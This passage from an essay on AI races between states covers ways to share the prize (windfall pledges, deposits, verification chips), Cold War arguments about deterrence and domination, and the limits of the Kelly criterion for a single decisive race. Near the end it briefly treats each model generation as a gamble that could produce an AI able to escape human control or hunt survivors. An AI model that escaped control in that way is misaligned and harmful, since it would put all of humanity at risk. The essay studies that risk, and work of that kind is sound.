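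If Fearon is right, the United States and China can't end up as badly off as countries without nuclear weapons could. But while a nuclear state can credibly threaten to use its weapons against an invader, it can't credibly threaten to use them because a rival stopped sharing its AI profits, so it could keep its independence and still lose its share. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller adds that a state might attack merely because its leaders believed a rival was about to escape deterrence.

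### Ways to secure a share

One proposal is to share the prize so that losing hurts less. Under a windfall clause, companies pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes before they know who will win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this pledge to the 2016 race model, in which the leader skimps on safety to stay ahead. Suppose the leader's AI would be only 50% safe without a pledge. Suppose also that, to each company, disaster is worth 0, keeping the whole prize is worth 1, and having it all given away is worth 0.6. A pledge of 62.5% of the prize then narrows the gap between winning and losing enough that the leader makes its AI fully safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because it is now certain to receive a smaller prize instead of having a 50% chance of the whole one.

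In the model, companies are also keener to join a pledge when the race is more dangerous, and they seldom want to leave it once they learn who is ahead. This is good evidence that a pledge could last through the race, at least in theory. It is much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, and the report concedes that a winner "may even gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings".

Tan calculates how much the loser must receive before competition stops pushing states to deploy too early:

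S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

With an 85% chance that the AI is safe (π), a loss of 100 from a catastrophe (D) and a deployment cost of 1 (I), the loser needs 48% of the prize. If the chance of safety is 99% and the loss from a catastrophe is only 10, a share of 8% is enough. The required share never exceeds half. An equal split would reduce the utility of a winner with log utility by only 0.69 units, but a dominant winner would have no compelling reason to accept even that loss.

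Under Tan's other proposal, a developer would deposit capital with an independent custodian before deploying its AI and get it back only after a safe deployment. To make the developer as careful as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible. Smaller deposits still help. In the example with 85% safety, a deposit of 20 raises the prize needed to make deploying first worthwhile from about 1.2 to 4.7. Tan accepts that a leader might still see losing the deposit as "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance". A winner powerful enough to ignore courts could probably also take the money back from the custodian.

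Pledges and deposits would be more useful if each side could check what the other was building. In their chapter of the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have to see many of a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable. Miles Brundage suggests accounting for the use of enough of each country's computing power that the rest is too small to matter, and cutting off chip supplies to those who break the rules.

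Special hardware could reduce the need for intrusive inspections. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has computed and, in some versions, block computations that break agreed rules. Rival blocs could each supply one of two processors that have to agree, so neither bloc needs to trust the other's design. Random checks would help catch tampering at the factory. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one device in every thousand would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

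Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on chips that only report would probably be more stable than one based on chips that enforce rules, because a state that detects cheating can respond immediately. Enforcement would prevent any government from dropping the agreement overnight, but a side that secretly found a flaw could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. If an agreement based on reporting collapsed, however, a great deal of unrestricted computing power would become available at once, and the race that followed could be very fast.

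The most promising use of such chips may be to hand over the share before anyone becomes dominant. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state could place its best model on other countries' secure chips. The leader couldn't withdraw the model or see how it was used, and the other countries couldn't copy or alter it. Each bloc might also be able to switch off much of the other's AI computing. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, because its rivals then have less reason to attack. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains for this reason. Aarne and Petrie consider their proposals speculative, and a leader would be giving up a large advantage.

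A staged exchange works similarly. Each side hands over a little, checks that the other has done the same, and continues, so if one side defaults, the other loses only one instalment. Powell recounts a result of Fearon's that offers some support. States bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as territory, need not fight as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. But the weaker side may still lose ground at every step, so peace alone doesn't protect its share. Staging also helps little if power shifts quickly. Splitting a six-month breakthrough into six monthly steps wouldn't reassure a state that could foresee the result.

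### Restraint that a state can reverse

A state can also protect itself by keeping the ability to start racing again. Suppose that when it detects the rival cheating, it resumes the race from behind, with a 40% chance of victory, a 50% chance of defeat at today's consumption and a 10% chance of catastrophe. With log utility, this late race is worth 1.24, whereas an undetected betrayal is worth 0. If the state always detects the cheating in time, the settlement can fail up to 66% of the time and still be better than racing from the start. The limit is 53% if it detects the cheating half the time, and 45% if it never does.

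The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 is one example. The Soviet Union secretly prepared new tests and resumed testing in September 1961. The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) cited this as evidence of Soviet duplicity and of the need for controls on disarmament. But the United States was testing underground again about two weeks later, so the broken promise did the Americans fairly little harm. The two governments signed a partial test ban in 1963.

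Secret cheating might do more harm with AI, because a rival could gain more from a few secret months of progress than from a few secret months of test preparations. Keeping chips and researchers ready would let an honest state resume quickly, but it would also let a dishonest one cheat quickly, and an inspector can't tell which kind of state is doing it.

### The Cold War argument over domination and war

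Hook had already argued about the value of restraint with the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell held that if the Soviet Union rejected every reasonable plan for joint disarmament, the West should give up nuclear weapons unilaterally, even if Communist rule followed. He argued that tyrannies had ended or softened before, but that nobody could recover from extinction. Hook thought that announcing this policy would invite Soviet demands, and that the West could best keep both peace and freedom by being willing to fight. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004) lists a further article by each man in the magazine that July, "Freedom to Survive" and "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

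Russell's case depended on domination being temporary. In 1962, Hook gave reasons to doubt this and argued, in effect, that disarmament didn't have the higher floor. People who resisted Hitler could hope for help from countries that were still free or still fighting him, but a Communist government with the world's only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels. People who had disarmed because they thought nobody could survive a refusal would hand the rebels over for the same reason. Hook also thought that surrender might not prevent a war, and that the West "may end up both Red and Dead".

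In 1980 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka stated the dilemma more exactly, as a choice between keeping nuclear weapons, with a smaller chance of nuclear war, and giving them up alone, with a larger chance of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival. He thought expected utility was of little use because nobody had reliable numbers to put into it. Maximin seemed too extreme, since it would favour disarmament however unlikely war was. He instead proposed a disaster-avoidance principle, under which people who can rank the disasters and their chances but can't measure them should choose the option least likely to lead to either disaster. On that basis he concluded that a utilitarian could permit nuclear deterrence.

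In the running example, the race has a 40% chance of ending in disaster, 30% from defeat and 10% from catastrophe. If a failed settlement also counts as a disaster, Kavka's principle favours settling when the chance of failure is below 40%. That threshold is close to the 39% and 45% found with log utility, and it doesn't require assigning a value to death. Without a settlement, the principle can favour racing, as in the earlier insurance example, where racing lowers the total risk of subordination or catastrophe.

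Critics objected that the principle ignores how much worse one disaster may be than another. If deterrence carried a 10% chance of nuclear war and disarmament a 50% chance of domination, the principle would favour deterrence even if war were a hundred times as bad as domination, whereas expected utility would favour disarmament once war was more than five times as bad. Douglas Lackey argued in 1982 that utilitarians should prefer unilateral nuclear disarmament. Robert Goodin went further in 1985, arguing that probabilities of nuclear war were too unreliable to gamble on, so governments should try to make such a war impossible.

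Hook rejected the slogan "red or dead". He called it absurd to think that war and surrender were the only alternatives, since the balance of terror could continue until the two sides agreed on controlled disarmament. McMahan (1986), a later critic of deterrence, also rejected the slogan, writing that the debate greatly oversimplified the issue because no policy made either outcome certain. No policy makes the outcome of an AI race certain either. But the balance of terror could stay much the same during years of diplomacy, while rivals in AI may have much less time because the technology keeps changing as they negotiate.

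Kavka meant his principle for disasters on roughly the same scale. Many possible nuclear wars would have left survivors who could rebuild, so someone could reasonably compare them with a long tyranny. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be harder to compare with tyranny, especially for people who care about future generations. They could accept Kavka's reasoning about the Cold War and still refuse to raise the risk of extinction by even a few percentage points to avoid a much more likely defeat.

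## Whether rules for repeated bets apply to a single race

Kavka's principle deals with one choice between disasters, whereas professional gamblers and investors have to avoid ruin again and again while still taking risks. Many of them use the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding what fraction of their wealth to stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. Someone following the rule never stakes everything on a bet they might lose, which seems to support a common argument against racing, that nobody should stake a civilisation on a single bet.

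### The Kelly criterion

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered how much a gambler should stake on each tip about the result of a game when the tips come over an unreliable wire.

Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays b dollars in profit for each dollar staked. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over a long series of bets, the logarithm of their wealth grows at an average rate per bet of

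p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This rate is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

bp/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Solving for f gives the Kelly criterion:

f = (bp − (1 − p))/b.

The top of the fraction is the expected profit on each dollar staked. If it is negative, the gambler should not bet. The formula can also be written as f = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + 1/b), which is below 1 whenever there is any chance of losing, so the gambler should then keep some money back however good the odds.

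With a 60% chance of winning at even odds (b = 1), the gambler should stake 20% of their current money. The table shows the results of 100 such bets for a gambler who starts with 1.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Median final wealth | Average final wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 94% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 7.5 | 51 | 82% |
| 40% | 0.78 | 2,200 | 46% |
| Everything | 0 | 83 million | about 10^(−22) |

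Staking everything gives by far the highest average but makes ruin almost certain. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* (2024) explains that a few extremely lucrative outcomes pull up the average.

A gambler who never risks everything can still lose money by staking too much. One who thought the chance of winning was 70% when it was really 60% would stake 40% of their money each time, and would probably lose money over a series of bets even though the odds were in their favour. Many gamblers therefore stake half of what the formula recommends, which still gives about three-quarters of the growth. Halving the stake seems wise for anyone who has to guess the odds, as every state in an AI race does.

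People often stake too much even when they know the odds. The investors Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Players could win up to $250. Eighteen players staked everything on a single toss, and 28% of all players went bust.

### The argument against one throw

The argument for applying these rules to AI is that a player who loses everything can't bet again. A race for a decisive advantage puts a country's whole future at stake, and a shared catastrophe would destroy everyone else's too. If a gambler holds some money back even with excellent odds, a government surely shouldn't stake everything it has.

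The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb has made the best-known general case for treating ruin differently from other losses. Suppose each visit to a casino carries a 1% chance of losing everything. If 100 people visit once each, on average one is ruined and the others are unaffected. But one person who visits 100 times has a 63% chance of being ruined along the way. In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Taleb and four co-authors argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits harms that stay local and allow recovery. When an action might cause irreversible ruin everywhere, they wanted its supporters to show that it was almost certainly safe. They applied this standard to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, whose accidents they considered local.

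A 1% risk taken once is still only 1%, but Taleb argues that people who accept one small risk of ruin for a good reason will accept the next for the same reason, so they should judge each risk as part of a lifetime of risks. This is a sensible warning about habits, but it is less helpful to a state that faces some chance of extinction whatever it does, because neither racing nor restraint could meet a standard of near-certain safety.

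The physicist Ole Peters gives the argument a mathematical form. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018, revised September 2026) describes a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average result is a gain of 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss. The average across many players is therefore very different from one player's average over time. Physicists call a process ergodic when the two averages agree, and Peters's approach is known as ergodicity economics.

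Peters and Adamou recommend the option that is almost certain to leave a person richer if they wait long enough. When gains and losses multiply wealth, as in the coin toss, this means maximising the average logarithm of wealth. When they are added to wealth, as wages are, it means maximising expected wealth. In an earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters complains that economists' freedom to choose any utility function can "justify reckless behaviour".

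Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning that nobody can leave it. If every round of a gamble carries the same chance of extinction, repeating the gamble eventually leads to extinction, however attractive the average payoff. Peters and Adamou's criterion would therefore reject the gamble in favour of any option that let wealth keep growing without that risk. But if both options carry some chance of extinction in every round, both end at zero and the criterion can't choose between them.

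### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing that Kelly's rule applies only to people who already have log utility. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a 1971 paper reprinted in 2011, he agreed that someone who follows the rule for long enough is "virtually certain" to end up richer than someone who doesn't. But a person may also care about how bad the unlikely outcomes are. Samuelson showed that the rule is never the best choice for any other CRRA utility curve, and that a longer series of bets doesn't make it a good approximation of the best choice.

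The 60% bets show how large the difference can be. Someone with γ = 2 should stake 10% of their wealth each time. To them, 100 bets at that stake are as good as a guarantee of multiplying their wealth by about 2.8, while 100 bets at the Kelly stake of 20% are exactly as good as not betting. Someone with γ = 0.5, who minds risk less, should stake 38%, almost twice the Kelly stake.

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson conceded that the log bettor will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he saw no reason to give up his own tastes for risk.

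Repeating a bet doesn't eliminate its risk. Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such flips. Taking all 100 carries only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall, but the loss could be as much as $10,000. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that the colleague was being inconsistent, because "the improbable loss will be very great indeed" if it happens. Anyone who would refuse one flip at every level of wealth they might reach should also refuse the series.

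The coin game with the $250 limit shows that Kelly's rule can also recommend bets that are too large for someone who cares only about average winnings. A player who followed it for 300 tosses would first bet $5 and win about $238 on average. The best strategy starts with a bet of about $2 and averages about $247. When winnings are capped, protecting the money one already has matters more than growing it quickly, much as it does for a state whose utility is close to its upper limit.

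The long run can also be very long. On the 60% bets, someone who stakes Kelly's 20% needs about 1,000 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) finds that Kelly bettors can pull ahead fairly quickly when risks are low, but may need a very long time when risks are high, as in many business ventures.

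Supporters of the rule accept most of this. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct but defends the rule as a practical tool for investors. Ziemba describes a simulation in which a gambler with $1,000 makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. In 1,000 trials, the Kelly bettor had a median final wealth of about $17,000 and finished ahead 87% of the time, but ended the worst trial with $18. Staking half as much lowered the median to about $8,000 and raised the worst result to $145.

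### Economists' replies to Peters

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, object that Peters misunderstands expected utility. The theory can describe one person's single decision and assumes nothing about what happens over time. The average it uses is a way of weighing possible outcomes, and nobody has to experience it. If they are right, Peters hasn't found a mistake in the expected-utility comparisons of racing with settling.

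They also construct a case where the option with the higher growth rate is clearly worse. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Under the first option, each round divides their wealth by 1,000, so they are sure to end up with less than a cent. Under the second, each round multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is divided by 10^200,000. The second option has the lower average growth rate because its rare loss is so extreme. But almost everyone would choose it, because it offers a more than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million.

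Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares expected utility theory with Peters's theory of maximising growth on a standard investment problem. Under expected utility, the best share of wealth to put in stocks is inversely proportional to γ. Maximising growth gives the same share only when γ = 1. Toda's harsher charge is that Peters's theory makes too few testable predictions.

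*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), by David Meder and colleagues, did test one. Participants behaved roughly as if they had log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and closer to linear utility when gambles added to or subtracted from it. Doctor and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the study because participants made 312 choices but their payment depended on only ten, picked at random, and was capped. Even if the finding is sound, it concerns how people adapt to the kind of gamble they face repeatedly, so it doesn't establish what a government should do in a race that happens once.

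### What a decisive race lacks

Kelly wrote that his argument requires "the possibility of reinvestment of profits" and a gambler who can vary the stake. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and couldn't reinvest the winnings, Kelly advised putting the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. He also wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

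A race for a decisive advantage meets none of these conditions. It happens once, so good and bad luck can't average out. A state can't race with a fifth of its independence and keep the other four-fifths safe. A winner could invest its new wealth, but not in another race of the same kind.

Without these conditions, only log utility remains of Kelly's argument. Someone with log utility who must stake everything or nothing would refuse any bet they might lose, if losing would leave them with nothing. But as the running example showed, they would accept a race at good enough odds if defeat leaves people something, or if death counts as zero utility.

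The online essay *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* makes a similar point about personal finance. On a bet with a 75% chance of winning at even odds, a person following Kelly's rule stakes half of their wealth. If they also have future earnings worth 20% of their savings, they stake 60% of the savings. If the future earnings are worth at least as much as the savings, they stake all of the savings, but they would still have the earnings after a loss. Whatever a defeated state would keep plays the same part in a race, so Kelly's rule can't replace an estimate of how badly the losers would live.

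### Kelly betting with a single bet

Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, extend Kelly's rule to a limited number of bets, including just one. Their gambler divides all their money among the horses in a race. Instead of seeking the fastest growth over an endless series, the gambler sets a target return and looks for the division most likely to reach it. The best share to put on each horse is proportional to

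P^η × Q^(1−η),

where P is the horse's true chance of winning and Q is the chance implied by the bookmaker's odds. At η = 1 the gambler follows the true chances, which is Kelly's rule. At η = 0 they follow the odds and get their money back whichever horse wins.

Arcos and colleagues show that people with CRRA utility would make these same bets, with η equal to 1/γ. Suppose two horses run at even odds and one has a 60% chance of winning. Someone with log utility should put 60% of their money on the favourite and 40% on the other horse, while someone with γ = 2 should split it 55% to 45%. The extension therefore supports Samuelson on the main point, because gamblers have to know how averse to risk they are before they can use the formula.

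The paper also shows that a series of bets is equivalent to one large bet in which the gambler divides their money among all possible sequences of results. So even a single bet can follow Kelly's rule if the gambler can spread the stake across outcomes. A state can't easily do that when the outcomes include its own victory and its rival's.

### Doubling the Earth

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended the opposite extreme. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, and would keep playing double or nothing. His conditions included that the new Earths really existed and that the worlds couldn't affect one another.

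After ten rounds, there would be 1,024 Earths with a probability of about 1 in 840, and otherwise none. The average is 1.22 Earths, so someone who values each additional Earth equally should play. Under Kelly's formula, a player would stake 2% of the Earth each time, which isn't possible. If the only choice is all or nothing, someone with log utility in the number of Earths would refuse.

Straight-line utility can be sensible. Suppose 1,024 people have a fatal disease, and a donor can afford to cure one person chosen at random. The donor can also risk the money, double or nothing, on bets with a 51% chance of winning. Staking everything on ten bets in a row would raise each patient's chance of survival from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 840. But if the donor could divide the money as finely as they liked and had unlimited time, staking 2% on each bet would eventually raise enough to cure everyone. Being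 able to stake only part of the money helps far more here than the small advantage on each bet.

Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen depends on a second Earth being worth at least about 96% as much as the first; otherwise, even one round is a bad bet. If the game has no last round, someone with linear utility will always prefer to play once more, and will therefore keep playing until everything is gone. Samuelson's defence of personal tastes implies that Bankman-Fried makes no mathematical error by accepting any fixed number of rounds, but it doesn't give him the right to bet on behalf of everyone else.

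FTX collapsed in November 2022. In a blog post that month, Pearson (2022) linked the collapse to the St. Petersburg paradox and to the difference between averages across people and averages over time. Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may well have contributed. But a jury later convicted him of fraud, including over the misuse of customers' money, so the collapse is a poor test of any betting rule.

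### A gamble with every model generation

Kelly's reasoning is more relevant if AI development is a series of gambles. Companies release new generations of models, and any generation might be the first that can escape human control. Companies also reinvest their winnings by using revenue and the models themselves to build the next generation. If each generation has a 90% chance of passing safely, the chance that ten in a row do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%.

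The 35% figure assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that today's safety methods fail on every powerful AI, and that otherwise they always work. Surviving the first powerful generation would then mean surviving the rest, so the chance of surviving all ten would be 90%.

The risk may also change with each generation. If it starts at 10% and safety research halves it each time, the chance of surviving ten generations is 81%. Amodei's objection to the picture of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds depends on such progress. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles each time because the models become more capable, the chance of surviving ten generations is only 28%. Developers would still have an 88% chance of getting through the first seven without a catastrophe, so a good safety record with weaker models is limited evidence that stronger ones are safe.

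Diminishing marginal utility makes each successive gamble harder to justify. On Jones's scale, death is 0 and an average American life today is 6. If each generation carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, then with log utility, ten generations are worth the total risk only if they raise consumption about 74,000-fold. With the same risk per generation and γ = 2, the first gamble is worthwhile if it at least triples consumption. The second is never worthwhile, because utility can't rise above 7 and survivors of the first gamble would already be near that limit.

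These figures compare taking the gambles with stopping for good. They leave out rivals who would carry on anyway and the longer lives that Bostrom counts. Still, the chance of surviving the whole series is a better guide than the risk of the next model alone, because a developer who judges each step separately can accept every one and end up with a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

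### Dividing the stake

Kelly's gambler controls risk by staking less. If AI developers slow down, researchers have more time to make each generation safer, and there are fewer gambles in a decade, but each gamble still puts all of humanity at risk. In Kelly's formula, slowing down changes p, the probability of winning, but leaves the stake at 100%.

Staged deployment can divide the stake when the harm stays where people use the AI. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of doubling the output of every business that adopts it and a 10% chance of destroying those businesses. A country that could share the gains and losses among its people should introduce it in 80% of the economy if it has log utility, and in 50% at γ = 2. But if an AI could copy itself and spread, testing it in even a single company might put everyone at risk.

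Sharing the results is another way to divide a stake, and it helps because one player's win can offset another's loss. In Peters and Adamou's coin toss, a player alone typically loses about 5% per toss. Two players who toss separate coins and split their combined wealth after each round lose about 0.2%, and three gain about 1.6%.

In an AI race, one side loses when the other wins, so an agreement that the winner will share could protect both sides very well against subordination. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning 100 and a 40% chance of being left with today's consumption of 1. With log utility, and ignoring the risk of catastrophe, the race is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 16. If both sides pledge to give the loser 20 and keep their word, the race is worth as much as a guaranteed 46, not far below the settlement of 50.

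A pledge offers no protection against a shared catastrophe, because everyone loses at once and nobody is left to honor it. The nearest thing to holding back part of the stake would be a shelter or distant settlement that could survive on its own and withstand an AI that might search for survivors. Even if it saved one person in 10,000 and humanity eventually recovered, almost everyone alive today would have lost everything.
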